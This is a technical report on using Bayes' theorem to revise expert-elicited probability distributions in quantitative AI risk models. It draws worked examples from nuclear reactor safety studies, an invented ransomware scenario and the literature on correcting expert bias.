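# Updating Expert Estimates in AI Risk Models with Sparse Incident and Evaluation Data

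## How an expert estimate is revised by data

A quantitative risk model calculates how often a harm will happen and how bad it will be. The analyst lays out a chain of events leading to the harm, assigns a number to each link, and combines the numbers. Engineers developed the method for systems such as nuclear reactors, where the worst accidents are too rare to count. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. That study broke a catastrophic reactor failure into smaller events, estimated the probability of each, and combined those probabilities into an estimate for the whole failure.

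Researchers have recently begun to build such models for harms that involve AI systems. In a typical scenario, a criminal group uses a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) to help with a cyberattack. Most of these harms have happened too rarely to give useful counts, and some have never happened, so the numbers in the models come largely from experts. A little evidence does arrive over time from incidents, evaluations and the occasional experiment. Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability, is the standard way to combine an expert's estimate with a small amount of data. The algebra is short, and most of the difficulty in applying it to AI is in getting the inputs right.

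### The parts of a risk model

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk by multiplying how often a chain of events starts, the probability that it runs to its end, and the size of the harm if it does. For deliberate misuse, it splits the first term into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year. AI could change these separately, the first by leading new people to try and the second by letting existing attackers work faster.

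This ransomware example uses invented numbers. Twenty groups each make five attempts a year, for a total of 100. To get into a victim's network, a group can trick an employee (probability 0.3) or exploit a flaw in software that faces the internet (probability 0.2). If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44. The group must then deploy its malicious code (0.5) and get the victim to pay (0.25). Because all three steps must succeed, their probabilities multiply, and an attempt ends in a payment with probability 0.44 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.055. At $2 million per successful attack, the expected annual total is 5.5 successful attacks and $11 million in damage.

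Each uncertain quantity in the model is called a *node*. Because nobody knows its exact value, the modeller gives it a probability distribution instead of a single number. Murray and colleagues build these distributions from experts' answers. For each node, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a degree of confidence that the true value lies between them. Murray and colleagues fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1, to the answers about probabilities. For quantities such as attempts or dollars, they fit a PERT distribution, a relative of the beta defined by a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws one value for every node, calculates the total harm, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution for the total.

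Murray and colleagues base much of their baseline, the risk when attackers have little or no help from AI, on historical frequencies and case studies. They had no direct counts for the AI-assisted version of each node. Writing in December 2025, they judged reports of AI incidents too scarce for robust quantitative analysis, and added that old incidents may reveal little about new models. They also considered red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw harmful behaviour out of a system, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with AI help than without it. Both are expensive, and both go out of date quickly because they concern one particular model. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts to infer each node from AI systems' performance on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), although this inference has its own problems. Even with this approach, a single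 risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the field under threat.

### Bayes' theorem for a single node

Suppose the node is the yearly rate of some event. Before looking at the new data, the modeller has a distribution for that rate, called an *elicited prior* if it comes from experts' judgments. It puts a lot of probability on rates the experts find believable and little on rates that would surprise them.

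Then someone observes one event in 4.89 years. The *likelihood* is the probability of that observation for each possible value of the node. If events arrive independently at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly one event in 4.89 years is then about 0.09 if the true rate is 0.02 a year, 0.37 if it is 0.2, and 0.04 if it is 1. The observation therefore favours rates near 0.2, but it doesn't rule out the other two.

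Bayes' theorem tells the modeller to multiply the prior by the likelihood at every possible value of the node, and then to rescale the result so that the probabilities add up to 1:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The *posterior* is the new distribution for the node. The modeller can use it to calculate a *credible interval*, a range that contains the node's value with a stated probability, given the model and the data. The model assumes that events arrive independently at a constant rate. If they don't, the interval can be narrow and wrong.

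The 4.89 years in this example are the *exposure*, which is the time, number of demands or number of trials during which the event could have occurred and been counted. People who collect incidents tend to leave out exposure, but the likelihood can't be calculated without it. Three incidents in a year suggest a much higher rate than three in a decade. For attempts per attacker, the natural unit would be attacker-years, so watching nine groups for two years gives an exposure of 18 attacker-years.

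### Updating a rate

The convenient prior for a rate is a gamma distribution. It covers all positive numbers and has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its mean is a/b. Write λ for the unknown rate. Leaving out constants that do not involve λ, the prior is

λ^(a − 1) × e^(−bλ)

and the Poisson likelihood of *x* events in exposure *t* is

λ^x × e^(−tλ)

Multiplying the two only adds the exponents:

λ^(a + x − 1) × e^(−(b + t)λ)

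The update adds the number of new events, x, to *a* and the new exposure, t, to *b*, so a gamma(a, b) prior becomes a gamma(a + x, b + t) posterior. Statisticians call a prior *conjugate* when it keeps its form in this way. Roughly, *a* acts like the number of events already seen and *b* like the time it took to see them.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook on parameter estimation gives a worked example for an initiating event, meaning one that starts a possible accident sequence. The prior is gamma(1.53, 10.63), with exposure in years, and the new data are one event in 4.89 years. The posterior is gamma(1.53 + 1, 10.63 + 4.89), or gamma(2.53, 15.52).

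| | Distribution or data | Mean or raw rate, per year | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | gamma(1.53, 10.63) | 0.144 | 0.017 to 0.37 |
| New data alone | 1 event in 4.89 years | 0.204 | |
| Posterior | gamma(2.53, 15.52) | 0.163 | 0.038 to 0.36 |

The posterior mean lies between the prior mean and the raw rate, and it always will, because it is a weighted average of the two:

(a + x)/(b + t) = [b/(b + t)] × (a/b) + [t/(b + t)] × (x/t)

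Here the prior's weight is 10.63/15.52, or 0.685, and the data's weight is 4.89/15.52, or 0.315. The weighted average is 0.685 × 0.144 + 0.315 × 0.204 = 0.163. The weights depend only on *b* and *t*. If an expert panel's prior has a large *b*, several years of observation will change the estimate only slightly, whether or not the panel's confidence is justified.

The upper end of the interval hardly changes, while the lower end more than doubles. This is because, within the range that is plausible under the prior, a single event is good evidence against the lowest rates but almost no evidence against the highest ones.

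If no events had occurred in the same 4.89 years, the raw rate would have been zero, which nobody should believe, and the posterior mean would have been 0.099. With two events, the raw rate would have been 0.409 and the posterior mean 0.227. One event more or less therefore moves the raw rate by 0.204 but the posterior mean by only 0.064. When counts are this small, whether the total is zero, one or two depends a good deal on luck, and the prior reduces the effect of that luck on the estimate.

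For the worst AI harms, the usual count of events is zero. Time without an event is still data. It increases *b* and leaves *a* unchanged, so the estimate falls. Murray and colleagues make a similar, informal argument about biological weapons, taking the lack of attacks in recent years to set an upper bound on the risk.

All of this assumes that the rate stayed constant while the data were collected. This assumption is much stronger for AI than for a pump or a valve. If a far more capable model is released halfway through a two-year window, dividing the number of incidents by two years gives an average rate that describes neither the year before the release nor the year after it.

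### Updating a probability

Some nodes are probabilities that a step succeeds, and the data for them are successes in a number of trials. The conjugate prior is then the beta distribution. Write *p* for the unknown probability. A beta(a, b) prior is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

and the likelihood of *x* successes in *n* independent trials is proportional to

p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)

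The exponents add as before, so the posterior is beta(a + x, b + n − x), with the x successes added to the first parameter and the n − x failures added to the second. The posterior mean is again a weighted average of the prior mean, a/(a + b), and the observed success rate, x/n. The weights are (a + b)/(a + b + n) on the prior mean and n/(a + b + n) on the observed rate.

In the invented ransomware model, attackers had a 0.3 probability of tricking an employee. Suppose this was the mean of a beta(3, 7) prior. A security firm now runs 20 simulated attempts with the AI tools in question, and nine succeed. If simulated attempts are as informative as real ones (a generous assumption), the posterior is beta(12, 18). Its mean is 0.4, two thirds of the way from the experts' 0.3 to the observed 0.45. The chance of getting into the network rises from 0.44 to 1 − (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.52, and the expected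 damage rises from $11 million to $13 million a year. The probability of tricking an employee has risen by a third, but expected damage has risen by less than a fifth because the attackers had another way in.

The weak point here is the assumption that the trials are independent. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this objection with phishing. An attacker whose first 100 deceptive messages fail learns from the failures and writes the 101st differently. The attempts are then neither independent nor equally likely to succeed, and a model that assumes they are will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach. The 20 attempts in the example, if they came from a fixed script, would measure the success rate of that script. A determined group would do better, and more trials with the same script would not show by how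 much.

### Updating in AI risk models so far

Touzet and colleagues recommend this kind of updating. They call Bayesian methods "the natural framework for AI risk" and describe an expert's judgment as a prior that modellers can combine with limited data, such as the results of a new model evaluation. They acknowledge that the choice of prior can be subjective. They also recommend revising risk models regularly as capabilities and threats change.

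Murray and colleagues chose the beta distribution partly because it is conjugate for probabilities, so an individual expert's curve for a step could be used directly in the formula above. Their rate nodes, however, use a PERT distribution, which does not keep its form when multiplied by a Poisson likelihood. The modeller would have to fit a gamma distribution instead or do the multiplication numerically. Murray and colleagues name the gamma as a possible extension but leave it out to keep the first version simple.

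Murray and colleagues report no case in which they used an observed count to update an expert's estimate and compute a posterior. Jackson and colleagues compare their approach with the other leading proposal, which uses a Bayesian network (a diagram of quantities linked by conditional probabilities) to judge when AI-enabled cyber risk crosses a threshold, and they describe no such update there either. These papers contain the recommendation to update and much of the method, but no complete example from AI. One may exist elsewhere, in print or inside a company.

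Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their paper grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, who placed validation and updating "among the most technically underdeveloped aspects of the field". Murray co-wrote the paper, so the model-builders are partly judging their own work. They attribute the problem mostly to a lack of data. The usual tools for checking a risk model require known outcomes, such as the flood records an insurer can use to check a flood model. No such records exist for catastrophic AI harms, and the models are meant to help people act before any do. This is a strong reason why nobody can validate a whole model from end to end, but a weaker reason for leaving every node unrevised, because many of the steps leading to a catastrophe are ordinary events that people can observe or test.

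The workshop participants did not settle how often to update, but they generally agreed that a substantive change in the evidence should prompt a revision and that a fixed calendar alone would not be enough. Jackson and colleagues list plausible triggers, such as a new capability evaluation, a newly documented attack campaign, the failure of a core assumption, or the release of a significantly more capable model. Only some of these provide data for a Bayesian update. A relevant evaluation result can enter a likelihood, but a new model release changes the quantity that the node describes. Pooling incidents from before and after the release would average two different rates, so the experts have to reconsider the prior.

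Murray and colleagues describe a plan to test their estimates, which is the closest thing to a planned update. They hope to register predictions before uplift studies in cybersecurity and then compare them with the results. Jackson and colleagues likewise suggest comparing such results with a risk model's estimates before integrating them into the model. This is the right order because a prediction recorded before the study, with its uncertainty, can serve as a prior. The same study can then be used first to test the experts' estimate and then to revise it.

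## Turning expert estimates into a prior distribution

The initiating-event example used a gamma prior whose two parameters were given, but experts don't state their estimates as parameters. A panel usually gives the analyst a median and a range, often from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Many distributions fit those numbers about equally well. The choice between them hardly matters when there is plenty of data, but it can change the estimate by a factor of four or five when no events have occurred.

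The panel's median and range depend on the method used to combine the individual answers. A later elicitation by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked experts how often reactor pipes of various sizes would break. Taking the geometric mean of the answers (averaging their logarithms) gave group estimates close to the medians of the panelists' own estimates. Arithmetic averaging gave much higher means and 95th percentiles, so the NRC did not recommend one set of frequencies for every use. From here on, this report takes the combined median and range as given.

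### Fitting a lognormal to a rate

Experts on rare events tend to think in powers of ten: once in a hundred years, say, give or take a factor of ten. Smith and Koonce (2015), in *Bayesian Inference in Risk Assessment*, a training course for the NRC, recommend the lognormal distribution for such answers. A rate is lognormal if its natural logarithm follows a normal distribution. Write μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of that logarithm. Then

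median = e^μ

error factor = 95th percentile / median = e^(1.645σ)

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

To fit the lognormal curve, the analyst divides the panel's 95th percentile by its median to get the error factor, then calculates σ = ln(error factor)/1.645. The 1.645 is the number of standard deviations between the median and the 95th percentile of a normal distribution. If the panel gave an 80% range instead of a 90% one, its upper end is the 90th percentile and the divisor is 1.282. Using 1.645 for an 80% range makes the prior too narrow.

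A lognormal is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so the ratio of its 95th percentile to its median equals the ratio of its median to its 5th percentile. Expert estimates often lack this symmetry. Suppose a panel puts the rate of some AI-assisted attack at 0.02 a year, with a 5th percentile of 0.004 and a 95th of 0.3. The upper end is 15 times the median, but the median is only 5 times the lower end. Fitting a lognormal to the median and upper end gives an error factor of 15 and a mean of 0.078 a year, while fitting it to the median and lower end gives an error factor of 5 and a mean of 0.032. Both fits keep the panel's median, but expected harm differs by a factor of 2.4 because the mean of a skewed distribution depends heavily on its upper tail. For a harm model, the upper end is usually the one to keep, and it is worth checking that estimate with the panel.

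The PERT distribution that Murray and colleagues use for rates gives zero probability to anything outside its minimum and maximum. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so no amount of data can move the posterior beyond those limits. A lognormal avoids this problem because it gives every positive rate some probability.

### Fitting a distribution to a probability

A lognormal prior can extend above 1, the maximum for a probability. This does no harm when the probability is tiny. For example, Smith and Koonce use a lognormal with a mean of 0.003 and an error factor of 10 for the probability that a standby pump fails on demand, and its 95th percentile is only about 0.011. But for the ransomware group's 0.3 chance of tricking an employee, an error factor of 5 would put the 95th percentile at an impossible 1.5.

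The logistic-normal distribution keeps probabilities between 0 and 1. The analyst converts each probability p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any real value, and fits a normal distribution to the log-odds. If the panel's median is 0.3 and its 95th percentile is 0.7, the log-odds are −0.847 and 0.847. Dividing the difference, 1.694, by 1.645 gives a standard deviation of σ = 1.03. The 5th percentile, converted back to a probability, is 0.07.

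A beta distribution also works, and because it is conjugate, the update needs no numerical work. Its parameters can easily be read as an amount of evidence. The beta(3, 7) prior in the earlier example has a 90% interval from about 0.10 to 0.55 and carries roughly the weight of ten trials. If a panel's range implies a thousand trials, the analyst should ask where the panel could have seen that many.

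### The small-break example

A small-break loss-of-coolant accident is a leak from a small break in a reactor's cooling system. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study gave the frequency of these accidents a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.001 a year and an error factor of 10. The 5th and 95th percentiles are therefore 0.0001 and 0.01, σ is 2.303/1.645 = 1.40, and the mean is 0.001 × e^0.98, or 0.0027 a year. The NRC's handbook on parameter estimation updates this prior with later data from US plants, which had no such accidents in 2,102 reactor-years.

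The lognormal is not conjugate to the Poisson likelihood, so the update has to be numerical. The analyst divides the range of rates into narrow bins, multiplies the prior probability of each bin by the likelihood, and rescales the results to sum to one. With no accidents in 2,102 reactor-years, the likelihood is e^(−2102λ). That is 0.81 for a rate of 0.0001, 0.12 for a rate of 0.001, and less than one in a billion for a rate of 0.01, so the data nearly rule out the top of the experts' range but have little effect on the bottom. The posterior mean is 0.00035, or 3.5 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years.

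Analysts often avoid the numerical work by replacing the lognormal with a gamma distribution that has the same mean and variance. Here that is gamma(0.164, 61.6), and the update takes one line: 0.164/(61.6 + 2,102) = 7.6 × 10⁻⁵. This estimate is less than a quarter of the one the lognormal gives.

| Prior | Posterior mean, per year | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, median 0.001, error factor 10 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
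| Gamma with the same mean and variance | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹² to 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Gamma with the same 5th and 95th percentiles | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻³ |

The lower end of the second interval is about one accident in 300 billion years. That figure comes from how the gamma density behaves near zero, not from anything the experts on the panel believed. When a gamma distribution's shape parameter is below 1, its density increases without limit as the rate approaches zero, while a lognormal's density falls to zero. The experts' distribution gives a 5% probability to rates below 0.0001 a year. The gamma with the same mean and variance gives 47% to those rates and 22% to rates below one accident in a million years.

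This difference is easy to miss before the data arrive, since the two priors agree on the two summary numbers that most people check. Event-free data expose it because they push the posterior toward zero, where the likelihood is nearly flat. For example, 2,102 reactor-years without an accident are about as probable at a rate of one accident in a million years as at one in a billion. The prior therefore determines how much probability such low rates get, and the analyst chose that part of the prior for convenience.

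The shortcut causes the most error when the count is zero. A single accident would have closed most of the gap, because the likelihood would then include a factor of λ, which removes the probability concentrated near zero. The posterior means would be 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ for the lognormal and 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ for the gamma.

### Checking the fit

This problem occurs in nuclear software. Lin and Johnson (2016), in *Discrepancy in the Results Generated from Bayesian Update of Lognormal Distributions*, compared the RISKMAN program's bin-by-bin method with the CAFTA program's matched-variance shortcut. They started from a lognormal with a mean of 10⁻⁵ failures an hour and an error factor of 10. With no failures, the bin-by-bin mean was 18% above the shortcut's after 10,000 hours, 2.4 times as high after 100,000 hours, and about ten times as high after 10 million hours. In one of their realistic cases, a gas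 turbine with no failures in 493 hours of running, the bin-by-bin mean was nearly five times the shortcut's.

Lin and Johnson attribute these gaps to numerical error in both methods, but most of the gap in the event-free cases arises because the two programs start from different priors. The bins do cause errors at the extremes. For a billion hours of operation, the bin-by-bin method returned the same mean for zero, one or two failures, because the mean could not fall below the lowest bin. The bins therefore have to extend well beyond any rate the data could favour.

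As the third row of the table suggests, the main remedy is to match percentiles instead of moments (the mean and variance). Experts gave percentiles, so the fitted curve should reproduce them. The variance of a wide lognormal comes mostly from very high rates that the experts thought unlikely. A gamma has a thinner upper tail, so it can match that variance only by putting much of its remaining probability near zero. A gamma fitted to the experts' 5th and 95th percentiles has a shape of 0.84, and its posterior mean agrees with the lognormal's. However, this gamma has a median of 0.002, twice the experts' figure, because a curve with two parameters can match three percentiles only by luck.

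A gamma shape well below 0.5 is a warning sign. After a long period without events, the posterior mean approaches the shape divided by the exposure, so a shape of 0.164 gives an estimate of about a sixth of an event over the time elapsed, however long that is. Matching a gamma to the mean and variance of a lognormal gives a shape below 0.5 whenever the error factor exceeds about 5.6. At an error factor of 30, which is not excessive for a harm that has never happened, the shape is 0.014.

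It is also worth taking a few minutes to rerun the update with a second distribution family that fits the experts' percentiles about as well. If the two posterior means differ enough to change a decision, either the panel has to give more detail about the region where the two priors differ, such as a 1st percentile, or the analyst has to report both results.

### Using less of what the experts said

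An analyst may not want to use the whole elicited distribution, because the panel may have known little about the node or may have given ranges that were too narrow, as experts tend to. The simplest alternative is a *noninformative prior*, which a formal rule derives from the type of data rather than from expert judgment.

A prior that treats all values as equally likely gives different results depending on the scale used. With 2,102 accident-free reactor-years, a prior that is flat in the accident rate gives a posterior mean of 4.8 × 10⁻⁴, while one that is flat in the square root of the rate gives 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. A prior that is flat in the logarithm of the rate gives no valid posterior when the accident count is zero. *Reference Analysis*, a review of formal rules for priors, warns that flat priors of this sort often hide unwarranted assumptions that dominate the result.

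The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule for choosing a prior that gives equivalent results whatever scale the parameter is expressed on. For event counts, the *Jeffreys prior* is flat in the square root of the rate, and an analyst can treat it as gamma(0.5, 0). For successes in a number of trials, it is beta(0.5, 0.5). The resulting intervals are close to conventional confidence intervals. Kelly and Smith (2011), in *Bayesian Inference for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, recall that one of them first met this prior as an unexplained formula in a procedure for estimating failure probabilities. The formula was (x + 0.5)/(n + 1) for x failures in n demands, which is the posterior mean under beta(0.5, 0.5).

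The Jeffreys prior, beta(0.5, 0.5), has a mean of one half, which is far too high for most failures. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) considers a new contrast agent introduced when an established one has a known serious-reaction risk of 1.5 per 1,000 patients. If 200 patients receive the new agent and none has a serious reaction, the Jeffreys prior gives an estimated risk of 0.5/201, or about 2.5 per 1,000. This is higher than the established agent's risk, even though no patient reacted, because the prior leaves out what doctors already knew about such agents.

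The *constrained noninformative prior* uses only one piece of outside knowledge, the mean. Atwood (1996), in *Constrained Noninformative Priors in Risk Assessment*, defines it as a generalization of the Jeffreys prior. Of all distributions with the required mean, it has the greatest entropy (loosely, it is the most spread out) on a suitably transformed scale. For a rate, it is gamma(0.5, 1/(2 × mean)). For a probability, it is approximately a beta distribution with a first parameter of about 0.5 and a second parameter determined by the mean. With a prior mean of 1.5 per 1,000, the 200 patients without a reaction lower the estimate for the new agent to about 0.9 per 1,000.

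The three kinds of prior can give quite different estimates from the same record. In an example from Smith and Koonce, an emergency diesel generator fails to start once in 75 attempts. The Jeffreys prior gives a posterior mean of 0.020, a constrained prior with a mean of 0.01 gives 0.012, and a full prior built from industry data gives 0.0074. *The selection of prior distributions by formal rules* (Kass and Wasserman, 1996) reviews rules for generating priors and concludes that with small samples it is "dangerous" to put faith in any default.

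With sparse data, the Jeffreys prior is best kept for nodes where the experts had no useful estimates, and for a reference calculation that shows how much the panel's estimates affect an answer. The constrained prior suits a node whose mean is credible but whose range is not. If the ransomware analyst trusted the panel's mean of 0.3 for tricking an employee but not its range, nine successes in 20 trials would give a posterior mean of about 0.44 under the constrained prior, compared with 0.40 under beta(3, 7). The constrained prior is riskier for a rate that spans orders of magnitude. Experts rarely state a mean for such a rate, so the analyst derives it from the fitted curve, and it then depends on the upper tail that the analyst had decided not to trust.

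The full elicited distribution is better when the experts have reasons for the ends of their range as well as its middle. In the small-break case, the constrained prior with a mean of 0.0027 gives a posterior mean of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ and an interval with a lower end of 9 × 10⁻⁷, one-fiftieth of the lognormal's. If engineers know of ways for pipes to fail that make a rate of one in a million years implausible, the constrained prior leaves that knowledge out, and 2,102 years without an accident can't replace it.

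## Correcting the prior for known expert bias

The priors described so far either use the panel's distribution unchanged or discard part of it. If experts tend to err in a known direction on some kind of question, the analyst can instead treat the stated estimate as an observation, like a reading from a somewhat noisy thermometer that tends to read low. The likelihood is then the probability that an expert would state this estimate, given each possible true value of the node.

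### The stated estimate as an observation

The usual version for rates, associated with the statistician Dennis Lindley and the nuclear risk analysts Ali Mosleh and George Apostolakis, works with logarithms:

ln(stated estimate) = ln(true value) + ln(bias) + noise

The bias is a multiplier, so a bias of 0.5 means that experts typically state half the true value. The noise is the scatter that remains after correcting for the bias, and it follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

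Suppose an expert puts a rate at 0.001 a year, and similar experts have typically stated half the true value, with σ = 1. If the analyst has no other information and starts from a prior that is flat in the logarithm of the rate, the posterior is lognormal. Its median is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and its error factor is e^1.645 = 5.2, which gives a 90% interval from about 0.0004 to 0.010. The analyst then uses this distribution as the prior when incident data arrive. This simple version takes the width from the record of past errors and ignores the expert's own range, so an expert who claimed an error factor of 2 would still get 5.2.

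The correction still matters when there are only a few data. With no events in 500 years of exposure, the corrected prior gives a posterior mean of 0.0014 a year, while a prior with the same σ but centred on the uncorrected 0.001 gives 0.0009. The data reduce the ratio between the two estimates only from 2 to 1.5.

Adding experts reduces the noise, but by less when their errors are correlated. Four experts with independent errors would halve σ and lower the error factor from 5.2 to 2.3. But experts in a small field read the same papers and talk to each other. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, four of them lower the error factor only to 3.7, and no number of them can lower it below 3.2. Adding experts does not reduce a bias that they all share. *The Assessment of Probability Distributions from Expert Opinions* (Mosleh and Apostolakis, 1986) models both this dependence and systematic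 bias, along with the random error of each estimate.

For the probability that a step succeeds, the same idea works on log-odds. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) describes a common form:

log-odds of corrected probability = γ × (log-odds of stated probability) + ln δ

Here δ shifts every estimate up or down. γ moves estimates away from 0.5 if γ is above 1 and towards 0.5 if γ is below 1. If experts typically state half the true odds, then γ = 1 and δ = 2, and the ransomware panel's estimate of 0.3 becomes 0.46.

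### The core-melt dispute

In 1979 Apostolakis and Mosleh applied this approach to the most prominent expert opinion in their field, the Reactor Safety Study. The study's distribution for λ, the frequency of reactor core melt, had a median of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year and a mode of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Environmental Protection Agency, thought the study too optimistic. After considering their objections, Apostolakis and Mosleh judged that the mode was most likely too low by a factor of ten. They therefore gave the study's estimate a likelihood proportional to λe^(−6667λ), which peaks at 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. One actual core melt in 6,667 reactor-years would give the same likelihood.

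They put the operating record in the prior. US reactors had run for 310 reactor-years without a core melt, but a serious fire had occurred at the Browns Ferry plant, which they counted as 0.03 of a melt. They represented this record with a gamma(0.12, 120) distribution. Multiplying this prior by the likelihood gave a gamma(1.12, 6787) posterior, with a mean of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. Norman Rasmussen, who had directed the Reactor Safety Study, cited their analysis before Congress in February 1979 as support for his results.

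In *On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method for Reactor Core Melt Frequency* (1979), Martz objected that Apostolakis and Mosleh had the method backwards, since opinion belongs in the prior and data in the likelihood. He updated a gamma(2, 12667) prior, equivalent to 12,667 reactor-years, with the 310 melt-free years and got a mean of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, slightly below theirs. Their *Reply to "On the Correct Use of the Bayesian Method for Reactor Core Melt Frequency"* (1979) pointed out that Martz had split their likelihood into two factors whose product did not equal it. Martz accepted the correction in *Corrigendum* (1980). With the proper prior, gamma(2, 6667), the mean rose to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, well above Apostolakis and Mosleh's.

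| Core melts per 10,000 reactor-years | Posterior | Mode | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apostolakis and Mosleh | gamma(1.12, 6787) | 0.18 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Martz, first version (withdrawn) | gamma(2, 12977) | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Martz, corrected | gamma(2, 6977) | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

The difference comes from how each analysis represented the 310 reactor-years. Swapping the labels "prior" and "likelihood" can't explain it, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the two in either order. Martz used the Poisson likelihood, e^(−310λ), while Apostolakis and Mosleh used a gamma prior proportional to λ^(−0.88) × e^(−120λ). That prior's shape of 0.12, far below the 0.5 at which the last section suggested caution, puts much of its probability near zero.

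Easterling (1980), in *Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency*, expressed this as imaginary data. The likelihood was equivalent to one core melt in 6,667 reactor-years, and the prior to minus 0.88 core melts in 120 reactor-years. Together they give 0.12 core melts in 6,787 reactor-years, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, almost back at the Reactor Safety Study's own mode. A short record with no melts had nearly cancelled a tenfold correction. Apostolakis and Mosleh had thought their prior was cautious because its mean was ten times the observed 0.03/310.

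Easterling was right about the prior. In their *Reply to "Comments on the Bayesian Method for Estimating Reactor Core Melt Frequency"* (1980), Apostolakis and Mosleh conceded that it gave too much weight to very low rates, and that they should have done a sensitivity study and shown several posteriors. But comparing modes overstates the effect of this error. The modes of the published and corrected posteriors differ by a factor of eight, while their means, which an expected-harm calculation uses, differ by a factor of 1.7.

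They did not concede that treating an opinion as evidence was a mistake, and they had the better argument, because interpreting data also takes judgment. In their first reply, they gave the example of reactor scrams (emergency shutdowns). The NRC had counted one failure in 7,908 trials, while the Electric Power Research Institute had offered several readings of the same experience, including zero failures in 114,332 tests.

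None of the letter writers tested the factor of ten, although Easterling remarked that the likelihood was the authors' personal assessment and seemed optimistic. If the authors had judged the study's mode too low by a factor of three instead of ten and kept the same gamma shape, Martz's corrected method would have given a mean of 8.9 × 10⁻⁵. This is less than a third of his figure, and a larger change than the disputed prior made.

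Lewis (1984), in *Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability*, took a more conventional approach, using an approximation to the Reactor Safety Study as the prior and the absence of any core melt as the only observation. The mean fell by a factor of 2 to 4, though he was illustrating the procedure and did not argue for the lower figure. Martz had also tried a gamma prior fitted to the study's uncorrected 5th and 95th percentiles, and 310 melt-free years lowered its mean by only 3%. Halving that prior's mean would take 9,177 melt-free years in total, so Lewis's approximation must have put much more probability on high rates. Two analysts could therefore start from the same study and disagree about whether the melt-free record was informative. Lewis (1988), in *Core-Melt Probability Update*, extended the method so that the estimate changes continuously as melt-free experience accumulates,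 with core melt defined as "core on the floor".

### Learning the bias from questions with known answers

Apostolakis and Mosleh had to guess the size of the bias. An analyst can instead estimate it by asking the experts other questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn, and comparing the experts' answers with the correct ones.

*Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (Clemen and Lichtendahl, 2002) corrects for overconfidence using data that Roger Cooke collected for a study of space debris. Seven experts gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the number of radar-tracked objects put into orbit in each of 26 years. If Expert 3 had been well calibrated, two or three of the true values would have fallen outside the 5th-to-95th percentile range. Instead, 18 did, with 12 below the 5th percentile and six above the 95th.

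Clemen and Lichtendahl's model has one multiplier for the expert's median and two more that stretch the lower and upper parts of the range. They gave each multiplier a diffuse prior and updated it with the 26 answers. For Expert 3, the posterior medians were 0.41 for the median multiplier, 2.07 for the lower stretch and 7.73 for the upper one. The expert's medians were therefore about 2.5 times too high, and the upper part of the range was about an eighth of the proper width. For a further year, the expert had given a range of 572 to 865, with a median of 712. The corrected range was 2 to 1,490, with a median of 335.

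Even 26 answers leave the size of the expert's bias uncertain. Two of the three multipliers had posteriors with two peaks, because some true values were close to zero and others were near the expert's estimates, and no single multiplier fit both groups. The correction also depends on the model. When the simpler lognormal model is applied to the same 26 medians, the estimated overstatement is a factor of 2.3 (90% interval 1.5 to 3.5), with a σ of 1.25. The corrected median for the further year is then 314, close to Clemen and Lichtendahl's, but the range is 36 to 2,800.

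The next table shows how much an analyst can learn from ten or twenty questions under the lognormal model. It assumes that the answers show an average bias of 0.5 and a σ of 1, as in the worked case, and that the analyst had no earlier view of either.

| Questions | Bias, 90% interval | Error factor implied by σ, 90% interval | Error factor for the next estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 to 0.89 | 3.3 to 15 | 6.8 |
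| 20 | 0.34 to 0.74 | 3.7 to 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Bias and σ known exactly | 0.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

With ten questions, the top of the plausible range for the bias is still about three times the bottom, and the noise is known no better. But carrying this uncertainty into the next estimate raises its error factor only from 5.2 to 6.8 (last column), because the noise in a single estimate was already larger than the uncertainty about the average. Ten good questions are therefore well worth asking, provided that the new question is exchangeable with them, meaning that the analyst would have judged them all alike before seeing any answers.

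When each expert has answered only a few questions, data from other experts can help correct their estimates. Clemen and Lichtendahl also fitted a hierarchical model, which treats each expert's multipliers as draws from a common population, so that one expert's record informs the estimated multipliers of the others. The model even allows a first correction for a new expert from the same population who has no record. If that expert gave a range of 400 to 500 with a median of 450, the model would change the range to 38 to 1,202 and the median to 417.

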